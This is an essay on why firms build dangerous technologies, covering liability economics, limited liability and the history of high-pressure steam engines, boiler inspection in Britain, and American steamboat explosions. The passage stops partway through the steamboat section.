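# Why firms pursue high-risk technologies: profit, competition and danger from steam power to advanced AI

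## When a dangerous technology pays the firm that builds it

A high-risk technology is one whose failure or side effects can seriously harm people, including people who did not choose to use it. Private firms have built many of them. In the nineteenth century they sold high-pressure steam engines, ran steamboats and strung electric wires over city streets. In the twentieth they put lead in petrol and built nuclear reactors. Since the 2010s a small group of companies has been building AI systems, and several of those companies' founders have warned of the dangers. Some of these technologies repaid their cost many times over, but all of them put people at risk who had no say in whether they were built.

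Money is the obvious reason firms pursue dangerous technologies, but how much of the record it explains is an open question. Anyone who claims that profit drove a technology has to specify whose profit, because often one party gains when another doesn't. An inventor earns from a patent or a head start, a manufacturer from making and selling the machine, and an adopter (a mine owner who buys a pumping engine, for example) from running it. An inventor can die poor while the adopters grow rich, and a manufacturer can make money from a machine that ruins its buyers.

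There are at least five competing explanations for why firms build dangerous technologies, and most real cases involve several. One is that the firm profits from the technology but does not pay for the harm it does to other people. Economists call such harm a negative externality, or external harm. If this is the main explanation, we would expect owners to know roughly how dangerous their product is, and to become more careful once they start having to pay for the harm.

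Competition can also push a firm to go ahead when it would prefer to wait or spend more on safety, because a rival would otherwise take the market. In that case, a rule that binds every competitor should change behaviour a good deal. Some founders go ahead even when the expected returns are poor, because they think their technology will do enormous good or want to be the people who built it. A government that wants a power station or a weapon can pay for it or take on the firm's accident risk, which brings in investors who would have stayed away. And sometimes people misjudge the danger. An engineer who stands beside the boiler every day shares the risk, and does so because he or she thinks the boiler will hold. These explanations can overlap, since a firm that has invested in a product has a strong reason not to look hard for evidence against it.

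### The firm's decision and society's

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build. Let B be its expected profit before any accident costs, q the chance of an accident, L the harm an accident would do, A everything the firm owns, and r the chance that a court or regulator actually makes the firm pay afterwards. A firm that cares only about money goes ahead if

B > q × r × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets, because nobody can collect more than the firm has. Society should want the project only if

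total benefit > q × L

and the total benefit here includes everyone's gains, customers' as well as the firm's.

In a simple example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, the firm's profit B is 100, which is also the project's whole benefit to society. The chance of an accident is 1%, the harm would be 20,000, the firm owns 500, and it would be certain to face a judgment after an accident (r = 1). Expected harm is 1% of 20,000, or 200, but the firm expects to pay only 1% of 500, or 5. The victims bear the other 195. So the firm goes ahead, expecting to gain 95, on a project that leaves society 100 worse off on average. The firm in this example has estimated everything correctly, and it has no rival, grand ambitions or government contract.

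A firm with assets of 20,000 would expect to pay the full 200 and would stay out, as would any firm worth more than 10,000. But even a firm that can pay may escape being caught. If r falls to 40%, a firm with unlimited assets expects to pay only 80 and goes ahead. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who escape being caught from those who cannot pay, two groups that earlier writers had treated as one. When a pollutant's victims fall ill decades later, r stays low however rich the firm is, and forcing the firm to hold more capital does not raise it.

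### Firms that cannot pay

The decision rule above, including the role of A, is the legal economist Steven Shavell's inequality for an injurer who is indifferent to risk, with r added. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, because the harm exceeds its assets and insurance. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. The same logic applies to an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars that is considering a nuclear plant which could do billions in damage.

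In Shavell's model, firms undertake too many risky projects and also spend too little on running them safely. Let x be spending on care and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A firm with assets y smaller than L instead minimizes x + p(x)y, so each dollar of care is worth less to the firm than to the people living nearby. In the worked example, suppose a safety device costs 20 and halves the chance of an accident. It would reduce the expected harm to the public by 100 but save the firm only 2.5, so the firm would not buy it.

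The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for accidents whether or not it was careless. Shavell proved that a firm with few enough assets will then take no care, and that care increases with assets above that level. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care avoids liability entirely, so it gains more from being careful. If the device counts as proper care, it pays for itself under negligence when a firm has assets of 2,000, whereas strict liability requires assets above 4,000. The drawback of negligence is that a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider whether it should be in the business at all.

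Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 took out full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. Governments can make insurance compulsory. The premium then includes the expected harm, so firms enter the business only when it is worth that expense, but whether they run it carefully depends on how well insurers can monitor them. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million with a compulsory $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than it would if it were uninsured and its own $200 million were at stake. Governments can instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell returned to both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*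 (2005). An asset requirement can shut out firms that ought to be allowed in. The owner of a chemical plant might gladly cover its expected losses of only $100,000 but be unable to cover a worst case of several million. Direct safety regulation avoids some of these problems if the regulator knows what to require, but it does not charge the firm for the harm that remains.

In practice, owners choose how much wealth (A) the firm has. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but no more. A parent company worth 50,000 can therefore put the dangerous project in a subsidiary worth 500 and face the same decision as the firm in the worked example. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) describes two further steps owners can take. They can finance the subsidiary with debt, because secured lenders collect before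 accident victims do. They can also wind the company up and take the money out. American state law commonly leaves shareholders answerable for three to five years after that, and many toxic hazards take longer to show. Tobacco and hazardous-waste firms had publicly acknowledged using subsidiaries to limit their liability. No general American rule makes a company hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance, which is why LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, calls tort liability (liability for wrongful injuries) "optional" for owners. Some nineteenth-century steamboat owners had too little to pay damages with, even without such arrangements.

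A serious defence of limited liability is that it lets firms raise money from people who could not supervise the managers. Simkovic, in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, grants that it may help capital formation and growth even while it encourages excessive risk. The defence is much weaker for a parent company and its subsidiary, since the parent is well placed to supervise. Defenders also argue, reasonably, that if the problem were as bad as the theory implies, the courts would be full of unpaid victims.

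Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied industrial pollution after a US Supreme Court decision, United States v. Bestfoods, narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up after an insolvent subsidiary. The decision mattered most in parts of the country where lower courts had held parents liable on broader grounds, because the narrow standard already applied elsewhere. They compared plants in the two kinds of region, including plants with the same parent. In the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution rose by about 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection. Production and employment did not measurably change, but investment in cleaner production processes fell by 15–17%.

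An effect of 5–9% is modest, but the decision left the cleanup law and the other pollution rules in place. More tellingly, the extra pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where A was most likely to fall short of L, as Shavell's model predicts. On unpaid victims, Akey and Appel list three chemical and mining companies that faced federal cleanup claims of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of each claim. Research described in Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* found a much larger figure, 39% more toxic emissions for each added layer of corporate hierarchy. This is a correlation, however, and firms may just put their dirtiest plants at the bottom of the hierarchy. All of this evidence concerns routine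 pollution. Catastrophes are harder to study because they are rare.

### Why danger also puts builders off

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues by contrast that a technology whose failures mostly hurt its own users cannot easily make the world much worse. People fly only if it is worth the risk to them, so those who fly are better off on average, crashes included. The worrying technologies are those whose victims are mostly non-users, such as viruses that can escape from laboratories. Even there, the more unsafe a technology is, the less reason anyone has to develop or use it, and making it safer is largely an engineering problem that everybody has some incentive to solve. Garfinkel therefore expects the external harm to shrink over time, unless an early accident is so bad that nobody gets the chance to fix the design.

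In Garfinkel's account, a harmful technology spreads only if each unit offers its users large benefits at small risk to themselves, each unit creates a large risk for others, and the technology's safety improves slowly. These conditions are hard to meet together, which is a fair reason to doubt that every frightening technology will turn out like the worked example.

The formula partly supports Garfinkel. If B stays at 100 and A at 500, even this nearly judgment-proof firm expects to lose more than it makes once q, the chance of an accident, passes 20%, so it gives up the project. Frightened customers would probably leave before then, which would lower B. But for society, the project stops being worth building once q passes 0.5%. Projects with a q between 0.5% and 20% are therefore too dangerous to be worth building but still profitable for the firm.

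The main reply to Garfinkel is that competition can outweigh a builder's own fear of accidents. During the Cold War, American planners knowingly traded accident risk against military readiness when deciding how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air. One of those bombers crashed in Greenland in 1968. Denmark, which governs Greenland, had declared itself free of nuclear weapons and had good reason to want the flights stopped, but it could not stop them. Garfinkel accepts that builders sometimes have such incentives but regards weapons of mass destruction as unusual. They are extremely valuable to whoever holds them, they are designed to endanger others, and much of their risk comes from bad human decisions, which engineers cannot easily fix.

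Commercial rivalry has a milder effect. Suppose a competitor will build the technology regardless, and staying out would cost the firm 50 in lost business. Building is then worth 150 compared with staying out, and the firm will build as long as q is below 30%. It can also reason, perhaps correctly, that staying out would not protect the victims. The contest becomes a race when being first is worth so much that each competitor is tempted to spend less time or money on safety. Researchers have built formal models of such races.

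Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, argues more broadly that most inventions help people, because invention is hard work and the usual way to profit from it is to make something others want. His exceptions include fossil fuels, whose damage went unappreciated, and military research, where large organisations can develop harmful things in secret. Neither exception requires a firm to knowingly harm strangers, because the danger of fossil fuels was underestimated and the demand for military research comes from governments.

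### How little innovators keep

If profit draws firms into dangerous technologies, the usual size of that profit matters. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value their innovations create. The estimate covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and counts only profit above the normal return on investment and risk. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the two numbers behind the estimate. Innovators capture roughly 7% of the gain in the first year, and their extra profit then decays by about 20% a year as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products come along, while the public continues to benefit. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

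The second digit of Nordhaus's 2.2% is probably unreliable. A commentator at Econlib (2004) could not follow how he arrived at the figure and thought a range would be more honest, but was not surprised that it was low, because corporate profits are only 10 or 15% of the economy. The share of the gain that firms keep also varies a great deal. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part, but nobody owns an improvement in weather forecasting.

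Even as a rough average, though, the estimate changes the conclusion of the worked example, which let the firm keep the entire benefit. If the firm keeps only 2.2%, a profit of 100 implies a total benefit of about 4,500, far more than the expected harm of 200. Society should then want the project, even though the firm pays for almost none of the damage. The firm keeps 2.2% of the benefit and pays 2.5% of the expected harm, and because these shares are nearly equal, its selfish decision is about as good as an impartial one. But if L rises from 20,000 to 2,000,000, the expected harm becomes 20,000, more than four times the benefit, while the firm still expects to pay only 5. The profit motive therefore leads to the worst decisions when an accident could be very large, even if the technology is very useful.

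The small average reward also makes it odd that anyone innovates for the money. One answer is that Nordhaus measured the rewards to innovators, and most of the value they don't keep goes to their customers. Some of those customers are businesses, so a mill or a railway may have good commercial reasons to adopt a dangerous machine even if its inventor earns almost nothing. People may also innovate for other reasons. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) mentions fame, which would mean that ambition drives many inventors more than greed does. A third explanation is that innovators are over-optimistic, which the economist Don Boudreaux credits to Nordhaus in Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004).

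The technology boom of the late 1990s fits that last suggestion. Nordhaus calculated that if the new internet and computer firms could keep 90% of the value they created, a jump in their productivity might justify about $6 trillion of extra stock-market value, close to what investors added between 1995 and 2000. If the firms kept only the historical share, the justified increase would have been about $400 billion. The profit those investors expected, B in the formula, seems to have been about fifteen times too high.

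## High-pressure steam in Britain, 1769–1880

Steam engines in eighteenth-century Britain mostly pumped water out of mines. In the engine that Thomas Newcomen developed in 1712, steam at about atmospheric pressure filled a cylinder and then condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the outside air pushed the piston down. The cylinder cooled at every stroke, and reheating it wasted coal. James Watt's design, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot for each bushel (84 lb) of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports that John Smeaton achieved a duty of 9.45 million with a Newcomen engine in 1772. Watt's engines reached 18 million at first and later 26 million.

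Even so, Watt's engine got nearly all its force from the vacuum. *Life of Richard Trevithick*, a partisan biography by Trevithick's son Francis, put the force on each square inch of the piston at 14 lb from the vacuum and only 2 or 3 lb from the steam, with about 8.5 lb of the total doing useful work. A vacuum can supply no more than atmospheric pressure, about 15 lb, but steam has no such limit. In 1802 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick ran an engine at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire with steam at 50 to 145 lb and a cylinder only 7 inches across. At 50 lb a piston needs about a sixth of the area it needs at 8.5 lb to exert the same force, so the engine could be small, cheap and light enough to put on wheels.

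High pressure saved fuel when the steam valve shut early in the stroke and the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing as it expanded. Steam that starts at 40 lb can do much more work by expanding than steam that starts at 3 lb. Charles Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* (1822) summarised the evidence that engineers gave to a parliamentary committee in 1817. One of them, Bryan Donkin, thought that the common high-pressure engine, which released its used steam into the air, saved little or no fuel. The large savings came when engineers combined high pressure, expansion and Watt's condenser in one machine.

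The danger rose with the pressure. In a cylindrical boiler with internal pressure p, diameter d and plates of thickness t, the pull on each square inch of the plate is pd/2t. In a boiler six feet across with plates an inch thick, that pull is 108 lb when the steam is at 3 lb per square inch and 1,800 lb when it is at 50. Halving the diameter halves the pull, which is why some makers built boilers out of narrow tubes.

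When a boiler bursts, the water does most of the damage. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its ordinary boiling point, and when the shell splits and the pressure drops, part of it turns to steam at once and keeps pushing. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), equated the explosive effect of each cubic foot of water in a boiler at 60 lb with that of a pound of gunpowder. Low-pressure boilers could kill too, usually by scalding. But many of them "owed their safety to their weakness", as William Chapman, a civil engineer from Newcastle, told the 1817 committee. Their rivets tended to leak long before the shell gave way.

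### Watt's objection to strong steam

Watt and his business partner, the industrialist Matthew Boulton, rejected high-pressure steam, which contemporaries called "strong steam". Their agent in Cornwall, William Murdoch, began experimenting with high-pressure steam carriages in the 1780s, but according to Technics History's *High Pressure, Part 2*, they thought little of the carriage and gave him no backing.

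Boulton and Watt also had a patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800. Nuvolari says it covered every engine with a separate condenser and even every engine that used steam as its "working substance". In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower developed an engine that used its steam in two cylinders, but the partners obstructed his attempts to perfect it. Some Cornish mine owners installed pirate engines by local engineers. Boulton and Watt sued, and in 1799 the courts upheld the patent.

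Economists disagree about how much harm this did. Michele Boldrin and David Levine, quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, argue that Watt stayed ahead "not by superior innovation, but by superior exploitation of the legal system". According to the summary of their argument in Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), the patent blocked high-pressure and other engines and delayed the industrial revolution by a couple of decades. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt’s Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, reply that the law of the time allowed patents only on specific devices, in this case the condenser, and not on general ideas. If so, anybody could have built a high-pressure engine without a condenser before 1800. They attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They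 add that the patent may even have sped up the development of high-pressure engines by giving Trevithick a reason to invent around it.

Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt’s Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, used new archival material to show that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. But Nuvolari says they refused to license Cornish engineers who were working on improvements. Both accounts may be right, since a firm can license people who want to use its engine and still refuse those who want to improve it.

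Whatever effect Watt's patent had, a wish to protect their market does not easily explain why Boulton and Watt left high-pressure steam alone. They charged a mine one-third of what their engine saved in coal compared with a Newcomen engine. If a mine had been burning £3,000 of coal a year, which a writer of the 1770s gave as the figure for any large engine, and a Watt engine halved the bill, the mine would save £1,500 and pay the partners £500. An engine that saved more coal would have earned them more, so until 1800 they had a financial reason to develop high pressure themselves if they thought it would work. Their inaction is consistent with real fear of explosions, but also with a belief that stronger steam would save nothing.

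After 1800 Boulton and Watt's interests reversed, because Trevithick's engines were replacing theirs. According to Trevithick, they wrote in 1803 to a gentleman in South Wales who was about to install some of the new engines, saying they had known about strong steam for a long time but "knew the risk was too great to be left to careless enginemen". They added, though it had no bearing on safety, that the invention was Watt's and that Trevithick's patent was worthless. This is an angry rival's paraphrase, and so is his later story that Watt had said Trevithick "deserved hanging" for introducing high pressure (Technics History suspects the speaker was Watt's son). Still, Boulton and Watt most likely believed their warning and also found it useful.

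### Trevithick and the Greenwich explosion

Trevithick was the son of a Cornish mine manager and had spent several years in the 1790s defending a competing engine in court against Boulton and Watt. After losing, he decided to do without the condenser. He worried about how much power would be lost by letting the steam escape, and asked his friend Davies Giddy, a mathematician. Giddy answered that the loss was always equal to the weight of the atmosphere, however strong the steam. An engine working at 3 lb would therefore lose about five-sixths of its force by giving up the vacuum, but one working at 45 lb would lose only a quarter. It would also save the power needed to work an air pump.

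His "puffers" began replacing the horse-driven hoists that lifted ore out of Cornish mines, and he and his cousin Andrew Vivian took out a patent in 1802. By the following autumn, one of his engines was pumping at Greenwich, near London. It had a round cast-iron boiler six feet across and about an inch thick. The boy in charge went to catch eels and left a labourer to mind the engine. The labourer thought it was running too fast and stopped it, but he did not remove a spanner that was holding down the steam lever. With the engine stopped, the steam could not escape, and the boiler exploded. The explosion killed three people immediately and a fourth soon afterwards, and threw a piece of iron weighing about 5 hundredweight (250 kg) more than 125 yards.

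Trevithick went to look and wrote to Giddy, asking him to calculate what pressure would burst a boiler an inch thick. He evidently had not known this when he sold the engine. He also mentioned that the boiler had been red hot the Sunday before, which had burnt all its joints, and wondered whether gas could have caused the explosion. He badly underestimated the danger, and nothing in the letter suggests that he knew of it and hid it.

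He had good commercial reasons to fix the problem, since he believed Boulton and Watt were doing their best to publicise the accident in the newspapers. He wrote that from then on he would fit two steam valves and a mercury gauge that would blow out and release the steam if the valves stuck, and would keep the fire away from cast iron. He later added a plug soldered with lead, which melted if the water fell too low. The devices were cheap, and the accident does not seem to have lost him much business. No customer stopped an engine because of it, by his account, and the gentlemen of South Wales told him that the bursting problem "can be made quite secure".

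The same letter reports orders for more than 700 horsepower at a patent fee of 12 guineas (£12 12s) per horsepower, or over £8,800 in total, and the buyers would build the engines at their own expense. Trevithick did not grow rich, however. He spent years on failed mining ventures in South and Central America, and when he died in 1833 his only possession of any real value was a gold watch.

### The 1817 inquiry

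In 1817, after a steamboat's boiler burst at Norwich, the House of Commons appointed a select committee to find ways to prevent such explosions. The boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder with one cast-iron end, fitted after the original end failed, and its safety valve carried too much weight. Giddy, who had by then taken the surname Gilbert, sat on the committee.

The members also heard about the explosion of a high-pressure boiler at a London sugar house. The man who boiled the sugar had complained that the apparatus would not do its work, and he was afraid to push it harder, so its maker fixed a day to show that it would. The maker's men piled weight on the safety valve until it was useless, and when a bystander objected they told him to mind his own business. The casting was less than an eighth of an inch thick at one place. The explosion brought the whole building down.

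Several witnesses argued that high pressure was dangerous because of how it tempted the men in charge. Alexander Galloway, an engineer, explained that a low-pressure engine worked best at about 3.5 lb. Raising the steam higher only made more work for the engineman, so he had no reason to do it, but a high-pressure engine went faster the harder he pushed it. Henry Maudslay, who had built the low-pressure engine of the boat *Regent*, said a rival had sworn to beat the *Regent* or blow up his boiler. Maudslay thought the rival would have done one or the other with a high-pressure engine, but his engine was low-pressure and he did neither.

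The case for high pressure came mainly from people connected with Cornish mining. Andrew Vivian, Trevithick's partner in the 1802 patent, attended on behalf of the owners of three of the county's largest mines, who hoped that Parliament would not interfere with high-pressure engines on boats "or in any other way". Thomas Lean, whom nearly all the mines employed to inspect their engines, estimated that high pressure had saved at least two-fifths of the coal the county burned, and in some cases three-fifths. John Taylor submitted a table of the work each engine did. The average engine had a duty of about 20 million, and the best high-pressure ones 43 to 45 million.

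The Cornish witnesses were extremely confident about safety. Lean saw "no danger whatever" in high-pressure engines and would have willingly sat on one of the cast-iron boilers during an explosion, because he was sure its underside would give way. Vivian thought the risk too small to discuss if owners tested their boilers every month. He knew of no accident with high-pressure steam in a cast-iron boiler, whereas a low-pressure boiler at the Wheal Abraham mine had scalded six men in 1811, killing three.

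The witnesses' confidence had some basis. Lean's boilers worked at 40 lb after passing a test at 300 lb, a much wider margin than the Norwich boat had. But Cornwall had only a few years' experience of large high-pressure pumping engines, and the witnesses were wrong to trust cast iron. Half a century later Marten called it "a most treacherous material" when exposed to fire, because it burst into many pieces that flew out at great speed. The witnesses also had a stake in the matter. The mine owners paid Lean, and Arthur Woolf, who also defended cast iron, held the patent on a cast-iron boiler. Some of their opponents had a stake too, since Maudslay built low-pressure engines and George Dodd ran low-pressure boats.

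Dodd's evidence suggests that buyers were already nervous about high-pressure engines. He had turned down the Norwich boat before the accident because it had one, and a party of Germans from Bremen who wanted to buy a steamboat at once had refused every boat on the river for the same reason. Passengers and boat buyers could spend their money elsewhere, but the men who tended a mine's boilers had less choice, and their employers were asking Parliament not to intervene.

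The committee began its report by stating its reluctance to interfere with private business, but it held that Parliament has a duty to act where "ignorance, avarice, or inattention" endangers people who lack the knowledge or power to protect themselves. It proposed that passenger steamboats should register, use boilers of wrought iron or copper, and have them examined by a skilled inspector. Each boiler would need two safety valves set to open at no more than a third of the pressure it had withstood in testing, with one valve out of the engineman's reach. Anyone who added weight to a valve would pay a penalty. The rules would have cost owners very little. Dodd had priced a safety valve at about £4 and a mercury tube at £2, while a boat's engine cost £1,000 or more.

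The committee gave the mine owners the outcome they had sought. It proposed no limit on steam pressure, and its rules applied only to passenger boats.

### Cornwall after the patent

Cornwall's interest in high-pressure steam came from the high price of coal, which had to be shipped from Wales. Boulton and Watt built 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801, and from 1777 to 1782 Cornish engines made up more than 40% of the firm's business. By the end, the mine owners had come to hate the royalty they paid the firm. When the patent expired, they stopped ordering from it. No longer paying the royalty, they neglected their engines for a decade.

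In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* after its first editor, Joel Lean. It reported each engine's design, operating procedure and duty, so that anyone could see which engines performed best and by how much. Around the same time, Trevithick built the first "Cornish" engine, which combined high-pressure steam with expansion and a condenser. He did not patent it and let others copy it.

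| Date | Engines | Duty (millions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | Smeaton's Newcomen engine | 9.45 | Nuvolari |
| 1798 | Cornish average | about 17 | Trevithick |
| 1817 | Cornish average | about 20 | Partington |
| 1817 | Best Cornish high-pressure engines | 43–45 | Partington |
| 1844 | Cornish average | above 50 | Nuvolari |
| 1844 | Best Cornish engines | above 100 | Nuvolari |

Between 1798 and 1844 the average duty roughly tripled. If coal prices had stayed the same, a mine that spent £3,000 a year on coal at the old average would have spent about £1,000 for the same pumping at the new one.

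Almost all of that gain went to the mines. In 1812 Arthur Woolf tried to sell his patented two-cylinder engine on Boulton and Watt's terms, for a share of the fuel savings, but most mine owners waited until the patent ran out in 1818. After that failure, Woolf invented a valve that made engines much easier to run and did not patent it. James Sims patented another two-cylinder engine in 1841, and the mines avoided it even though it was the second-best performer in the *Reporter*. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari counted British steam-engine patents by the inventor's address. Cornwall's share was 9.4% before 1813, the largest after the London area, but 0.9% from 1813 to 1852, when its engineers were building the most efficient pumping engines in the country.

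Engineers lived on fees and reputation. Trevithick charged £66 to rebuild a large engine at the Dolcoath mine in 1799, a job he estimated at £1,300. Mines hired engineers job by job, and good results in the *Reporter* brought the next commission. Mine owners tended to hold shares in several mines, so they still made money when an improvement spread from one mine to its neighbours.

Nuvolari attributes much of the rise in duty to information sharing. This is plausible, because nobody had a theory that could predict how a new design would perform, so engineers had to learn from each other's results. But the *Reporter* and Trevithick's high-pressure design arrived at almost the same time, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from publishing results and how much from higher-pressure steam. The fastest improvement also came when copper mining was booming and the mines were putting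 up new engines.

Most of Britain outside Cornwall, including Lancashire, kept to Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s. William Fairbairn, a leading Manchester engineer, spent many years urging manufacturers to adopt high pressure and complained of their "fears and prejudices". Some engineers did not believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 one calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, although the duties reported in Cornwall were already much higher. The northern districts had little reason to check, and the engineer John Farey accused them of apathy about how much fuel they burned. Mill owners had heard the same warnings about explosions as mine owners and had access to the same patent-free design. The clearest difference was that the Cornish had a large coal bill to cut, so they stood to profit more from saving fuel. Boulton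 and Watt had once taken a third of the fuel savings, far above the 2% or so that Nordhaus estimates innovators usually keep. But high-pressure pumping spread in Cornwall when inventors were earning almost nothing from it beyond their fees.

### Inspection and insurance

By the middle of the nineteenth century, northern mills were using high-pressure steam, with boilers standing among hundreds of workers. Explosions were common because many engines were cheap, built by makers who did not understand them and run by careless men. Fairbairn attended many of the inquests. At one in Bolton, held after an explosion killed fourteen people, the jury returned a verdict of manslaughter against one of the firm's partners.

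Such verdicts required somebody to establish the cause, which was difficult because the explosion destroyed the evidence and often killed the witnesses, and the owners did not want to incriminate themselves. Juries heard theories that electricity had caused the explosion, or that the steam had decomposed into explosive gases. In other cases, owners and boiler makers blamed the attendant for letting the water run low, and if the attendant had died, he could not dispute it. In the terms of Shavell's model, an owner who was able to pay might still be unlikely to be made to.

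In 1855 Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers set up what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, with 271 members. For a yearly subscription, its inspectors examined a member's boilers and reported any defects. If a boiler they had approved exploded, the association would pay up to £300 for damage to the boiler and surrounding property. By 1874, according to the biography of Fairbairn on Electric Scotland, it had 768 members, 2,689 boilers under inspection and an income of £5,236, or a little under £2 per boiler. The association was a mutual body without shareholders, but commercial companies sold a similar service, including the Midland Steam Boiler Inspection and Assurance Company, where Marten was chief engineer.

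Very little of the £2 can have gone on paying claims. Fairbairn reported in 1863 that the association had had three accidents in eight years among an average of 1,600 boilers, or about one a year for every 4,300 boilers. At that rate, a fair premium for £300 of cover would have been about 1s 5d (7p in decimal money). Nearly all the rest paid for inspection and running the association. The association offered the guarantee mostly to show that it trusted its own inspectors. In Shavell's analysis of insurance, this kind of arrangement works because the insurer can see how careful the customer is. But the guarantee covered only property, and the owner's payment did not reflect the harm an explosion would do to the workers.

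An inspector's main job was to examine the boiler and its flues from the inside. He looked for plates that rust had thinned, especially under leaking joints and where the boiler rested on damp brickwork, and for narrow grooves where the metal flexed as the pressure changed. Mineral scale was another hazard because it kept water off the plates and let them overheat. He also checked for fire tubes too long and wide to resist the pressure outside them, manholes that weakened the shell, and overweighted safety valves. Filling a boiler with water and pumping up the pressure was a useful test for new boilers, but Marten warned that dangerously corroded old boilers had passed it at double their working pressure.

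Marten collected every explosion he could find from 1800 to 1866, including some abroad. There were 1,046 of them, with 4,076 deaths, and for 397 he could not assign a cause. His British figures for the next four years are better. They cover 219 explosions, which killed 315 people:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn, corroded or burnt plates | 89 |
| Bad construction, defective fittings or want of repair | 69 |
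| Low water, scale, mud or flues set too high | 28 |
| Excessive pressure, including overloaded valves | 25 |
| Outside or uncertain causes | 8 |

The first two rows make up 72% of the total, and both concern the condition of the boiler, for which the owner or maker was responsible. By Marten's separate count, careful attendants should have prevented 54 of the 219, about a quarter. Marten was an inspection company's engineer, so he had an interest in concluding that inspection would have caught nearly all of these faults, but the Manchester association's record supports the same conclusion. That record is weaker evidence than it appears, because owners who volunteer for inspection are probably more careful to begin with.

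The larger problem was that only a small portion of steam users chose to join the association (Nuvolari, citing the historian P. W. J. Bartrip's 1980 study of the state and the steam boiler). In Cornwall, its chief engineer found it very hard to persuade owners to strengthen their fire tubes with iron hoops, because they could not believe that a boiler would burst unless it was short of water. Across the country, there were still about fifty explosions a year, killing sixty or seventy people.

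The state did little to regulate boilers for most of this period. Government inspectors reported on explosions in locomotives and mines, and coroners held inquests. Fairbairn told a French colleague in 1863 that a man could otherwise make any kind of boiler he liked, as long as he answered for the results. He acknowledged that he and his friends had founded the association partly "to prevent Government interference". In 1869 and again in 1870, Parliament considered a bill to put every boiler in the country under official inspection. The association opposed it and got a select committee instead, which recommended in 1871 leaving responsibility with the owners and improving the coroners' inquiries.

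Within a few years the association had partly changed its mind. Its own work had shown that inspection could prevent most explosions, and owners who did not belong to it were still running old and dangerous boilers. It continued to oppose compulsory inspection, but in 1875 and 1876 it asked the Home Secretary to create an expert tribunal that would investigate every explosion and could prosecute whoever was to blame.

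## Steamboat explosions in the United States, 1816–1860

In the United States, high-pressure steam spread fastest on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries). Boats on the calmer eastern rivers mostly used low-pressure engines of Boulton and Watt's type, working at 4 to 8 lb per square inch. Western boats had to run against swift currents in water too shallow for a heavy engine. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) puts their pressures at 50 to 125 lb in the early years and above 200 lb by the mid-1850s. Fuel was plentiful in the West, but money and skilled labour were scarce, so buyers wanted an engine that was light, cheap and easy to repair, even if it was crude.

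Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimate that travel on western steamboats grew from about 31 million passenger-miles in 1825 to nearly 2 billion in 1860. The early boats lasted about two years on average, according to White (2019) in *Blood and Steam*, so owners had little time to earn back the price of a boat.

The first deadly explosion came in June 1816, when a boiler on the *Washington* threw scalding water over its crew near Marietta, Ohio. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 boats that blew up on western waters over the next three decades, and 45 in the rest of the country. Snags (sunken trees) were a more common danger. The historian Louis Hunter, quoted in Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Steamboat Disasters*, blamed snags and similar obstructions for nearly three-fifths of steamboat accidents up to 1849.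 But explosions killed far more people per accident. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in 1840 that 103 explosions had killed 886 people and 73 collisions with snags had killed 118.

### Saving time at the landing

A western boat carried a row of up to seven boilers, each a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across. Inside each boiler, two tubes called flues carried hot gas from the fire through the water. If the water didn't cover the flues, the exposed metal would overheat and weaken, and a flue could collapse or the whole boiler could burst. According to Bernhardt, a steamboat boiler typically had only an inch of water above its flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive boiler.

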